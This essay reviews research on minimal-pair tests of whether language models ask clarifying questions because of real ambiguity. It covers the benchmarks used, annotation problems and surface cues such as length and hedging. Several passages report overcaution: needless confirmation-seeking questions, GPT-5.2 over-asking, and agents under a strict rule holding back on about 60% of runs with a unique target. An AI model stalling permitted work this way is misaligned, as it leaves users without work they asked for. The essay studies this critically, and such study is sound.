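# Minimal-pair tests of whether language models ask clarifying questions because of real ambiguity

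## What would a minimal pair show about a clarifying question?

A clarifying question asks the user for information needed to settle what a request means or requires. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually answer a request straight away, but they can also ask a clarifying question. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, use the example "Who won the US Open?" A model that answers "Novak Djokovic" has assumed that the user means the men's singles. If the user meant the women's singles, the right answer was Coco Gauff, and "Which event?" would have been the better reply.

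A request has real ambiguity when at least two reasonable readings call for different responses and the available context does not settle which one the user means. Unlikely readings don't count. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but Zhang and Choi point out that it typically does not, so a listener has no need to ask. By the same rule, the 2026 benchmark *One More Turn, Less Regret* leaves out names with one overwhelmingly dominant meaning, because they test whether a model avoids a sensible default. It also leaves out questions whose answer stays the same under every reading.

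Context includes everything the model is given, such as earlier messages, documents and pictures. In *IRIS* (2026), a study of questions about images, two participants asked about a mug in a picture that contained two mugs. The same question would have been clear if the picture had contained only one.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about 12,000 queries, gives examples of several sources of ambiguity. "Tell me about the source of Nile" is lexically ambiguous because the phrase can mean the river's origin or a board game. "When did he land on the moon?" is referentially ambiguous because nobody can tell who "he" is without context. "Tell me how to reach New York" is clearly worded and gives the destination, but it leaves out the starting point.

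A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to carry it out correctly. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents (language models that carry out long tasks with software tools), distinguishes this from ambiguity of meaning. It defines an ambiguous request as one with several potentially complete answers, and an underspecified request as one with no solution until someone supplies the missing information. The New York request is underspecified, but it also meets the definition of real ambiguity given above, because each possible starting point calls for a different route.

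### Three explanations of the same question

Suppose a model replies to the New York request with "Where do you start from?" It may have asked because it worked out that the route depends on the starting point. If so, *conflicting readings* of the request produced the question, and the model would answer a version without the conflict instead of asking.

A *surface cue* could also prompt a clarifying question. Surface cues are features of the wording, such as length, a hedge, a vague word or a question form, that a model can detect without working out the possible readings. If short requests tend to be ambiguous, a model could learn to ask for clarification whenever a request is short, and it would usually seem to recognize ambiguity.

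Some evidence suggests that a request's wording affects whether agents ask, separately from what is missing. Pu and colleagues removed details from task descriptions, sometimes by deleting them outright and sometimes by replacing them with a vague phrase such as "the file". Although the same detail is missing either way, the vague phrases often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, whereas deletion seemed to make them more likely to recognise the gap and ask.

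Other material in the prompt may also act as a cue. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, none newer than the GPT-4.1 generation, factual questions with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The models asked clarifying questions less often when given the passages, whether or not the original question was ambiguous. When the models were asked to judge ambiguity directly, the passages mostly made them more likely to choose the label "unambiguous". Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that a question is answerable. This reading is plausible but not established, because passages also carry information.

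The least interesting explanation is a *fixed rate*, where the model asks in a certain share of conversations, whatever the prompt. Training that rewards questions, or a standing instruction to check with the user, could cause this. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists several kinds of needless question, including confirmation-seeking, where the model has correctly inferred the user's intent but still asks the user to confirm it. Models also seem to differ in how readily they ask. On Pu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little.

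### Why the rate on ambiguous prompts is not enough

The clarification rate is the share of prompts in one condition to which the model replies with a clarifying question. If a model asks such a question for 80 of 100 ambiguous prompts, the cause could be the prompts' conflicting readings, a cue that happens to occur in 80 of them, or a habit of asking four times out of five. The test has no clear prompts, so it can't rule out any of these explanations.

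An older result shows how misleading it can be to test models only on ambiguous queries. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to label queries as ambiguous or clear, the smaller ones, from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, tended to call most queries ambiguous, including the clear ones. They would have looked excellent if scored on the ambiguous queries alone. On the pronoun queries, half of which were ambiguous, the largest Llama 2 model had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 33.33% when its prompt included two worked examples. A model that gave every query the same label would get exactly these scores if F1 is averaged over the two labels, because its F1 would be two thirds for the label it always gives and zero for the other.

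A model that can label a question as ambiguous may still not ask for clarification. In Su and Cardie's study, models often recognised 60–80% of ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of them. For both labelling and asking, the rate on ambiguous prompts needs to be compared with the rate on clear prompts.

The comparison needs minimal pairs, because clear prompts chosen without regard to the ambiguous ones may differ from them in many ways besides ambiguity. The term comes from linguistics, where two words that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat", show that the difference in sound can change the meaning. *BLiMP* (2019) applied the idea to language models with pairs of sentences of which only one is acceptable English. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it identifies the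 acceptable sentence. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes that the pairs need to be controlled for length and word frequency. For clarifying questions, a minimal pair consists of an ambiguous version and a clear version of a prompt that are otherwise as alike as possible.

Matching can make a large difference, as research on a problem related to clarification shows. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no available answer. As a control, they trained a simple classifier that uses only word counts. On two collections whose answerable and unanswerable questions came from separate sources, it scored 0.94 on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Word counts were enough because the two groups of questions used different words.

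The same kind of classifier scored 0.24 and 0.48 on two collections of minimal pairs. The 0.24 is much worse than guessing, probably because the classifier had learned from one member of a pair and then gave the near-identical partner the same label, which was bound to be wrong.

### Send the draft to Anna

In one possible minimal pair, an assistant can send email and see the user's contact list, and the user writes "Send the draft to Anna". The list holds two people called Anna in the ambiguous version, and one Anna and one Maria in the clear version. The wording of the request and the number of contacts are the same in both, and nothing else in the conversation helps identify Anna.

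*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies a similar case, "email Alex about the launch", and its definition of ambiguity applies here. For a mention *m* in a situation *S*, let *C*(*m*, *S*) be the set of candidates that remain plausible given the instruction and the surrounding data. The mention is ambiguous when this set has more than one member. With two Annas the set has two members, and replacing one Anna with Maria leaves one.

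The clarification rate on clear versions is the false-ask rate, because a question there is unnecessary. Subtracting it from the clarification rate on the matched ambiguous versions gives the pair difference. For the Anna pair the explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | Two Annas | One Anna, one Maria | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting readings | Asks often | Rarely asks | Large |
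| Surface cue in the request | Asks as often as the wording prompts it to | Asks equally often | About zero |
| Fixed rate | Asks at its usual rate | Asks at its usual rate | About zero |

A model that asks in 80% of cases with two Annas and 5% with one has a pair difference of 75 points, which neither the wording of the request nor a fixed habit of asking can explain. If it asks in 80% of both, the pair difference is zero and the second Anna has nothing to do with the 80% rate. These rates must come from many pairs, or at least many replies, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs.

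Real models may well mix the three. A model that asks in 30% of all conversations out of habit, and also reacts to conflicting readings, might ask in 90% of the ambiguous versions and 30% of the clear ones. Subtracting the clear rate from the ambiguous rate removes the effect of habit and leaves 60 percentage points.

The Anna pair cannot distinguish a model that responds to a cue in the request from one that asks at a fixed rate, because either model would ask equally often for both versions. To separate them, the experimenter has to change the wording while keeping the ambiguity the same, and measure whether the clarification rate changes (the cue effect). A crossed design varies both wording and ambiguity. The predictions also assume that one version is ambiguous and the other is clear, which has to be checked separately.

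### What the difference leaves open

A pair difference shows that the model's behaviour depends on the feature the experimenter changed, but not what computation produces that behaviour. One model might represent both Annas as possible recipients, detect that the choice matters, and ask. Another might search the contact list for the string "Anna" and ask whenever it finds more than one match. Both models would ask at the same rates on this pair. If the user had just mentioned which Anna was waiting for the draft, however, the second model would still ask and the first would not.

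Something like this may have happened in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiments. One of their methods let a model act only if a single candidate was clearly better supported than the rest. Under it, models always held back on truly ambiguous tasks and never on tasks with one plausible candidate, which looks like perfect discrimination. But they completed only 31.7% of all runs. They never chose a wrong tool or target, so they must have held back in the other 68.3%.

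The gap between the 40.0% "safe success" rate and the 31.7% completion rate suggests that only about 8% of the runs involved truly ambiguous tasks. In roughly 60% of runs, then, the models held back on tasks to which the researchers had assigned a unique target, apparently because of lookalike candidates or the strictness of the rule. The reported over-clarification rate of zero excludes these runs because it counts only tasks with one plausible candidate.

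More pairs can rule out more shortcuts, but they only test behaviour, and evidence about what happens inside a model has to come from its internal activity. Kamiński and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states (the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt) of six models. The classifiers separated answerable from unanswerable items well, with average scores of 0.94–0.98 within a collection.

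In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models on texts in which one invented word replaced two real ones. When the two words had unrelated meanings, the models' internal activity came to reflect the meaning that fitted the context. When the invented word covered two similar things, such as mango and papaya, the activity stayed general. Counting clarifying questions would not reveal this difference in how the models represent the two sorts of word. But finding information in a model's hidden states does not establish that the information affects its replies.

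A pair difference of zero also needs careful interpretation, because it may reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the readings a question has in the world from those a particular model knows and can answer. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films may fail to ask because it has no second answer to weigh. The Anna pair largely avoids this problem by putting both candidates in the contact list.

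A minimal pair can't rule out that a model detects both Annas and guesses anyway. People often let ambiguity pass. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with language models in task dialogues, found that people's clarifying questions were rarely directly about linguistic ambiguities.

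## How can a test establish that one version is ambiguous and the other is not?

The Anna pair is easy to label because the experimenter writes the contact list. Most test questions come from people who did not mean to be ambiguous, so someone has to decide afterwards which questions are. Researchers have asked annotators to list a question's readings, checked whether its valid answers conflict, and run tasks repeatedly to see whether agents still complete them, but all of these methods can mislabel a version.

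### Annotators list the readings

AmbigQA (2020) starts from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google and that can be answered from Wikipedia. Annotators decided whether each question was ambiguous. If it was, they rewrote it once for each reading they found and answered each rewrite. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?" One rewrite replaces "the new fallout game" with "the fallout 76 game", and its answer is Appalachia. AmbigQA covers 14,042 questions and estimates that over half of the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous.

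AmbigQA has ambiguous questions, unambiguous questions, and disambiguated rewrites of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie used all three to measure how often models ask clarifying questions. They counted 2,460 rewrites for 575 ambiguous questions, or about 4.3 each. Only the rewrites can serve as the clear versions in minimal pairs, because the unambiguous questions are about other subjects. Even the rewrites are imperfect matches, because they are sometimes longer than the originals.

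An annotator can only list the readings that come to mind, so a question labeled "unambiguous" may have a second reading that nobody thought of. Questions labeled "ambiguous" also often have only one plausible reading. The questions in ClearVQA, which are about images, were intended to be ambiguous. *AmbiSteer* (2026) reports a manual check of 1,928 of them, taken from the part of ClearVQA where a phrase is supposed to fit more than one thing in the picture. The researchers judged 51.6% ambiguous. They judged another 32.8% unambiguous because the picture showed which thing was meant. They could not decide on 5.9%, and 9.6% were too poor to judge.

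A second annotator helps, but high overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement on one kind of query. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two of the authors labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only four. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.875. But all four disagreements were among the 20 queries in the "CLEAR-hard" category, a rate of one in five. The annotators agreed on all 40 of the clear queries picked at random. The clear version of a minimal pair is probably more like the hard queries, because it has to resemble its ambiguous partner.

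The same two annotators also independently wrote a clarifying question for each of the 20 ambiguous queries. Their wording differed, but they identified the same ambiguous entity and the same options. This is a better check than a yes-or-no label, because two people can agree that a query is ambiguous while having different readings in mind.

### Ambiguous to whom?

Cole and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They tried several ways of predicting AmbigQA's ambiguity labels from the outputs of PaLM, a Google language model. The best reached 58% accuracy, not much better than the 53% they would have got by calling every question ambiguous. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that all queries are somewhat ambiguous, even though people who type a question usually believe they have said enough.

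Cole and colleagues' examples are more persuasive than the 58% figure, which may only show that their methods were weak. "Where is the world cup going to be?" is normally a question about the host country, but a fan who lives in that country may want to know the cities. "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" looks clear, but its answer depends on the date. They conclude that ambiguity depends on both the interpreter and the query.

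They also separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. If *q* is the question, *a* an answer and *d* a reading, then

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *d*) · P(*d* | *q*),

where the sum runs over the readings. Ambiguity spreads out P(*d* | *q*), while ignorance spreads out P(*a* | *d*). A model may give five different answers for either reason, which is why difficulty can pass for ambiguity.

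The objection rules out a "clear" label that holds for every reader, because P(*d* | *q*) is different for the fan and for a foreigner. But an experimenter who specifies who is asking, where and when can still label a version clear if one reading is so likely that a question would be unwelcome. That cut-off is a judgement. A question about a clear version is not automatically a mistake, because the model may have found a reading that the annotators missed.

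This problem affects minimal pairs less than it affects unrelated questions. If both versions of a question about the Packers leave the date open, the model's requests for the date should add about equally to both clarification rates, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels them out. This fails when the model asks about the date nearly every time, because a further ambiguity can then hardly raise the rate.

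### Valid answers in conflict

A common automatic method has a model answer a question several times and treats varied answers as a sign of ambiguity. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, argue that this confuses variety with ambiguity. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can produce Tbilisi and Atlanta because "Georgia" can mean the country or the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" can produce Rome, Italy and Europe, but these are all true, so nobody needs to ask which one the user meant. Variety can also come from a model inventing answers, and a real ambiguity can go undetected if the model knows too few.

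By one proposed definition, a query is ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under a single interpretation. In practice, annotators assign two answers to the same interpretation if one response could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. Several filming locations for one film therefore share an interpretation, because they form a list. The peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows also share one, because they describe the same place at different levels of detail. So do a band and its vocalist, as two aspects of the answer to who sings a song.

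Their benchmark, QuireQA, has 4,703 queries. Of the ambiguous ones, 1,512 have a problem that is visible on the surface ("what is the") and 737 have one that requires knowledge to detect (the Georgia question). The unambiguous ones include 1,458 closed queries, which have a definite answer or a limited set of answers, and 996 open queries, such as how to organise a desk, where many compatible answers will do.

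Some of these questions came from AmbigQA, and the new definition changed many of their labels. Of 1,679 questions, Lee and colleagues moved 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. Their totals imply that 605 questions were originally labeled ambiguous, so about a third of those changed, compared with only 1.4% of the unambiguous ones. Not all of the 206 were annotation errors, since AmbigQA's rule of one rewrite per answer suits its original purpose of finding every plausible answer. But a test of clarifying questions shouldn't penalize a model for simply saying where the bristlecone pine grows.

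Mislabelled versions shrink the pair difference. Suppose a share *x* of the supposedly ambiguous versions are really clear, and a share *y* of the supposedly clear ones are really ambiguous. If a model asks at rate *h* when a version is really ambiguous and at rate *f* when it is really clear, the measured difference is

(1 − *x* − *y*)(*h* − *f*),

provided that mislabelled versions draw questions at the same rates as correctly labelled ones. With the error rates implied by the relabelling, 34% and 1.4%, a flawless model would score about 65 points instead of 100.

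Lee and colleagues also built a detector, ARCHIVE. A small classifier first filters out queries whose ambiguity can be detected from their wording. For the rest, a language model writes up to ten candidate answers, and another model judges whether the answers in each pair imply each other, contradict each other or do neither. A final classifier combines these judgements with a numerical encoding of the query.

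On factual questions without supporting text, ARCHIVE running on Qwen2.5-14B scored 61.3 out of 100 for ambiguous questions and 85.7 for unambiguous ones on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The best competing scores were 50.9 and 72.4. A method that relied on the frequency of different answers scored zero on the unambiguous questions.

The comparison somewhat favours ARCHIVE, because the correct labels follow the definition it was designed around. A further experiment on all the queries reveals a more serious problem with using it to validate minimal pairs. When Lee and colleagues removed the judgements about conflicting answers and kept only the encoding of the query, the average F1 over the four classes fell from 85.6 to 80.7. Most of the performance therefore did not depend on those judgements, so the definition is more useful than the detector for this purpose.

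Applying the definition still takes a lot of judgement, because someone has to decide which answers are valid and when giving two of them together would mislead. Two authors independently labelled 150 queries and agreed on 88% (kappa 0.81), but a third of the queries had surface-detectable ambiguity, which is probably the easiest kind to recognise. The benchmark also excludes questions whose answer depends on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", and 321 of the 2,000 sampled AmbigQA questions because their answers change over time. These are close to the cases that worried Cole and colleagues, so part of the agreement comes from excluding the hardest cases.

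Conflicting answers also don't rule out a dominant reading. QuireQA counts "What does Billy Preston play?" as ambiguous (basketball for the athlete, piano for the musician), though most people who ask may mean the musician. Clear versions of such queries add a minimal descriptor, such as "the musician".

### Agents attempt the task

Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal whether information is missing. An agent may not need to be told a file's name, for example, if it can open the folder and find only one file there. Pu and colleagues therefore had agents attempt the tasks. Their benchmark, LHAW, draws on three existing collections: TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company), SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) and MCP-Atlas (work with many software tools). They looked for tasks on which agents made good progress with full instructions, so that failures with incomplete instructions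 would more likely come from the missing information.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, first marks pieces of information that it could remove from a task (goals, constraints, inputs or background). It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for *criticality* (how much damage a wrong value would do) and for *guessability* (how easily an agent could recover the right one). The priority of a piece is criticality × (1 − guessability). For example, a required output file name that an agent could never guess has a priority of 1, while an equally critical input file that it could find by looking in a folder has a priority of 0.5.

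The model then writes variants with one or two pieces deleted. Agents attempt each variant several times, and Pu and colleagues compare the end states, meaning which of the task's checkpoints each attempt passed. The table lists the resulting classes, with counts for 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany and for the finished benchmark.

| Class | Result over repeated attempts | Candidates | Finished benchmark |
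|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All fail | 146 | 121 |
| Divergent | Some succeed, and end states vary | 54 | 94 |
| Benign | All succeed | 15 | 70 |
| New task | All reach the same end state, which completes the task as now written | 18 | 0 |

The researchers chose what to include in the finished benchmark, so its proportions don't show how often a deletion matters. The "new task" class is a useful safeguard against treating a different but complete request as ambiguous. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", every agent will fail the original check, but the shortened request is complete, so an agent has no reason to ask about it. Pu and colleagues used a language model judge to find such cases and dropped them.

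The outcome-critical label works well on MCP-Atlas. With full instructions, the five agents solved 88–100% of the tasks behind these variants in at least one of three attempts. They solved only 8–14% with the information deleted, but 52–76% when they could ask a simulated user questions.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the label depends heavily on the agent. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants without help, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 26%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%. Sonnet did not need the missing information for nearly half of these tasks, so it would be unfair to count not asking about it as a failure to notice ambiguity.

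An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the deletion. In TheAgentCompany, no reference model ever fully completed four of the 13 chosen tasks, even with full instructions, so all attempts at a variant of these tasks would probably fail whatever the researchers removed. When there are few attempts, an agent may also fail them all by chance. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³).

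Letting the tested agents define the ambiguity has a deeper problem. Success in these trials means matching the original, complete task. If all the agents share a habit that produces the deleted value, the variant counts as benign, even though another user could have meant something else by the same words. The trials therefore measure whether those agents needed the information. That is reasonable for finding out when a question would have helped a particular agent, but it is a poor way to define ambiguity when comparing agents. A fairer procedure would label the variants with agents that are not in the comparison, run the complete task as many times as each variant, and confirm that putting the information back restores success.

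The classes do not reliably predict asking either. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of trials on outcome-critical variants and 58% on benign ones. When the researchers had it plan explicitly before acting, it asked in 77% of trials on outcome-critical variants and 88% on benign ones, the opposite of the expected order. There were only 15 benign variants, so neither difference is strong evidence.

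Deletion can also damage the wording. Pu and colleagues removed a colour code and the words "horizontally centered" from a spreadsheet task. The instruction to change the header colour no longer specifies the colour, as intended. The other instruction became "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which any spreadsheet already satisfies. An agent that asks about that sentence may be reacting to its odd wording.

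### A checklist for a valid pair

People who did not write the pair should apply these checks, and the model under test should not influence the labels. The faulty pair is the request for users aged 18–34 and its shortened version.

| Check | "Send the draft to Anna" | "Find me all users" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent readers find the same two or more readings in the ambiguous version | Pass: they name the two Annas | Fail: they find only one reading |
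| The readings call for responses that cannot both be right | Pass: the user wants one Anna to get the draft | Fail: there is no second response |
| No reading is an obvious default | Pass, if the user writes to both Annas about equally often | Fail: "all users" is the default |
| Nothing within the model's reach settles the matter | Pass, if earlier emails don't connect either Anna with the draft | Fail: the request itself settles it |
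| The clear version has one reasonable reading for the same user and context | Pass: the list has one Anna | Pass: the age range is explicit |
| The model can reliably carry out the clear version | Pass, if it sends the email correctly in repeated trials | Pass, if it filters by age correctly in repeated trials |
| The versions differ only in what creates the ambiguity | Pass: one name in the contact list changes | Fail: the deletion shortens the request and changes the task |

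The conditions in the Anna column need careful checking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* also requires the candidates to be clean alternatives, not misspellings or loose near-matches. If the same Anna had two entries, one with a typing error, a program that counts names would treat them as an ambiguity, even though either entry would reach the right person.

The Anna design can fix the faulty pair. The request becomes "Find me all users in the campaign's age range" in both versions. In the ambiguous version, the company's files describe two current campaigns with different age ranges. In the clear version, one of the two campaigns has ended.

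## Which surface cues come with ambiguity, and how can a design separate them?

Correctly labelled pairs can still make a poor test if their wording predicts the labels. If every ambiguous version is shorter than its clear partner, a model that asks about short requests will ask much more often about the ambiguous versions without comparing any readings.

Earlier tests of language understanding had this problem too. For SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Models then had to identify which of the three relations held. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with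 34% for always giving the most common label.

This happened because the workers often wrote a true sentence by dropping words or replacing an exact number with "some" or "at least", and a false one by adding "no" or "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. The best of the three models they retested labelled 93.4% of the items correctly when the caption-blind classifier had also got them right, but only 72.7% of the others.

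In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed having experts make small changes to test items that change the right answer but keep the artefacts. For example, changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" makes a true description of a picture false. A model passes only if it answers every item in the resulting contrast set correctly, so one that relies on the artefacts fails because it gives the same answer throughout. Models scored up to 25% lower on contrast sets for ten datasets than on the original tests.

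Minimal pairs for clarifying questions use the same logic as contrast sets and have the same limit. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can write every variation of an item. They also advise against checking a model's answers while editing. An experimenter who keeps rewording a request until a particular model asks a question will probably add whatever cue that model reacts to.

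### What tends to come with ambiguity

Length is the most obvious cue, because leaving something out makes a request shorter. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives the example "Don't spend too much", which leaves out what to save. People omit such details because listeners can usually infer them.

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) grouped 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs by phrasing. One group contained long messages with little specific information, and another contained short, vague requests with some personal background. The assistants asked a clarifying question in 11.9% of replies to the short, vague group, 8.1% of replies to the long group and 6.7% of replies to a baseline group. After adjustment for topic, model, source and length, the long group's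 excess over the baseline could have been due to chance.

Baek and colleagues conclude that asking depends on how the missing information is presented rather than how much is missing. That would be a cue effect, but the evidence is only suggestive. The two groups of messages score similarly on an automatic measure of specificity, but this doesn't show that they need clarifying questions equally often. One of the long messages asks for an exam study plan and gives the student's age, location and mode of study, which may be enough to start on. In one of the two largest sources, the long group did draw more questions than the baseline. To hold length fixed, an experimenter can choose an edit that keeps the word count or add neutral words to the shorter version.

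People who don't know what they want tend to hedge and to leave out details, so hedging accompanies ambiguity. Baek and colleagues give the example "any laptop you'd suggest? not really sure what I need". In an early draft of their analysis, hedge-heavy requests formed a separate group, but the group disappeared when they removed a duplicated column from the data. Hedging instead went along with talk about one's own situation.

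Both versions of a pair should contain the same hedge or none, and the hedge must not create a new reading. For example, "Maybe send the draft to Anna" leaves open whether to send it at all. Ready-made lists of hedges need checking for the same reason. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a table of hedging language in academic writing and counts "many" as a hedge, along with "might" and "probably", but "many" makes a quantity vague when it appears in a request.

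Vague quantifiers and prepositions, such as "a few" and "near", are harder to hold fixed because they are often the source of the ambiguity. A test should also include requests that contain these words but need no clarifying question, such as "Give me a few ideas for dinner", where either three or five ideas would do. As a rough measure of vagueness, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) averages human ratings of how concrete each word is, taken from a dictionary of about 40,000 words. Experimenters could match the two versions of a pair on this average.

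Pronouns and demonstratives, such as "it" and "that one", are ambiguous when the context offers no referent or several, but usually the context offers exactly one. An experimenter can keep the pronoun and change what it could refer to. "Move it to Friday" is clear after a message that mentions one meeting and ambiguous after one that mentions two. Wildenburg and colleagues similarly took 273 sentences from an older test of pronoun understanding and changed the gender or number of one possible referent so that only the other fitted the pronoun.

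*AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) keeps the pronoun and both names but changes the verb phrase. In "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", "she" is clearly Emily. In "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian", "she" could be either woman. Readers of a sample of the clear sentences chose the intended person 68% to 92% of the time, depending on the template. For the ambiguous sentences, most were unsure or marked the sentence as ambiguous.

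The verb itself is still a cue here, since "bored" describes a feeling and "saw" does not. The linguistic rule behind these templates suggests a way to remove it. A verb such as "bored" leaves the pronoun open when the pronoun is its subject, and a verb such as "liked" leaves it open when the pronoun is its object. Combining the two gives four sentences:

| Verb | Pronoun as subject | Pronoun as object |
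|---|---|---|
| bored | Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian (ambiguous) | Emily told Jessica that Brian bored her (clear: Emily) |
| liked | Emily told Jessica that she liked Brian (clear: Emily) | Emily told Jessica that Brian liked her (ambiguous) |

Each verb and each position now occurs once in an ambiguous sentence and once in a clear one, so a model has to use both the verb and the position to tell which sentences are ambiguous.

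Question form can come with ambiguity because an indirect request leaves more to infer. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) annotated 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more often indirect, implicit or fragmentary, and had fewer politeness markers. A cue that accompanied ambiguity in 2023 may therefore be a less reliable sign of it now.

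Question marks may also affect how often assistants ask for clarification. In Baek and colleagues' long, information-poor group, assistants did so in 9.3% of replies to prompts with a question mark, and the group's overall rate implies about 6.4% for prompts without one. The two sets of prompts may differ in other ways, but the gap is reason enough to write both versions of a pair as questions or both as commands.

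Politeness often varies along with other cues. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, which compared people and models in task dialogues, found that people's clarifying questions often contained ambiguous references, apparently as a polite way to invite correction. Politeness also changes the length and form of a request. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) compared eight levels of politeness. On one test, the politest English prompt has 25 words and opens with "Could you please", a blunter one is a plain 16-word command, and the rudest has 31 words and includes an insult and a threat.

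Tone can affect how a model responds. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately when the prompt was rude, but it did not test whether tone affects how often they ask for clarification. To test that, a cleaner comparison would be "Please send the draft to Anna" and "Okay, send the draft to Anna", which have the same length and form.

The subject of a request can signal ambiguity because people are vaguer about some subjects than others. In Baek and colleagues' data, 46% of requests about relationships and emotions belonged to the vague, personal group, compared with 9% of requests for information and news. A model could seem to recognise ambiguity just by asking more clarifying questions when a request is about relationships. Minimal pairs remove this cue because both versions of a request have the same subject.

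A sentence template is a problem when every question that follows it leaves something out. Cole and colleagues decided not to test ambiguity prediction on SituatedQA, a collection of questions whose answers depend on time or place, because its questions tend to follow templates that omit the time or place. Each template should produce ambiguous and clear versions equally often.

### Deletion, substitution and addition

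The edit that turns one version into the other determines which cues remain. Deleting a detail from a complete request makes the ambiguous version shorter, and it may read as if something is missing. Such edits can easily leave a trace, as in SNLI, where workers wrote sentences based on captions. Every word came from the caption in 8.8% of the sentences that had to be true, compared with only 0.2% of the others, probably because workers wrote some of the true sentences by just removing words from the caption.

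Adding words to clarify a sentence makes the clear version longer, as when "Don't spend too much" becomes "Don't spend too much cash". Wildenburg and colleagues' DUST collection has 2,123 pairs of underspecified and more specified sentences. They count 1,613 that come from wikiHow instructions to which an editor had added clarifying information.

One study tested whether models could tell which sentence in a pair was more specified. The best model, Mistral 7B, was right 74% of the time. Always choosing the longer sentence would be right at least 76% of the time, because it would get all 1,613 wikiHow pairs right. Mistral's score is therefore not evidence that it used anything better than length, although it may not have used length at all.

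Added words can also make the clear version awkward. Zhang and Choi found that models tended to do better with an ambiguous input plus a clarifying question and its answer than with a rewritten, unambiguous input. They attribute this to the rewrites, which change as few words as possible and so sound less natural. If a model asks about a clear version because the wording is awkward, the false-ask rate goes up and the pair difference shrinks.

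Substituting one phrase for another can keep the length almost constant, but it may insert a vague or unusual word. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) presents Orchid, a benchmark with four ambiguous variants of each of 1,304 programming tasks. In its three parts, the ambiguous variants are on average only 0.6% to 2.9% shorter than the originals, but their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, is 4.5% to 17.8% higher. A model might therefore ask about an Orchid task because the wording is odd. Rewriting the clear version until it is equally odd would remove this cue.

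All three edits fail for some ambiguities. Wildenburg and colleagues left out words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", because they could not build pairs that differed by a single minimal change. A design can avoid this problem by keeping the request the same and changing the context, so that an earlier message mentions either a river or a loan.

Experimenters who have to edit the request can at least make the ambiguous version longer in some pairs and shorter in others. Adding information sometimes creates ambiguity. "I have a call at ten. Move it to Friday" is clear, but "I have a call at ten and a review at two. Move it to Friday" is ambiguous. If a test has equal numbers of pairs where added words create the ambiguity and pairs where deleted words do, with length differences of similar size, short length no longer predicts ambiguity.

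### Blocks, bowls and "a few"

Sometimes a single edit introduces both the cue and the ambiguity. For *Beyond Single Models*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) wrote a program that generates instructions for a robot at a table with three red, three yellow and three green blocks, and one bowl of each colour. Every ambiguous instruction has a clear partner that differs in one phrase. For example, "two red blocks" becomes "a few red blocks", "on the yellow bowl" becomes "near the yellow bowl", "red" becomes "crimson", or "block" becomes "item".

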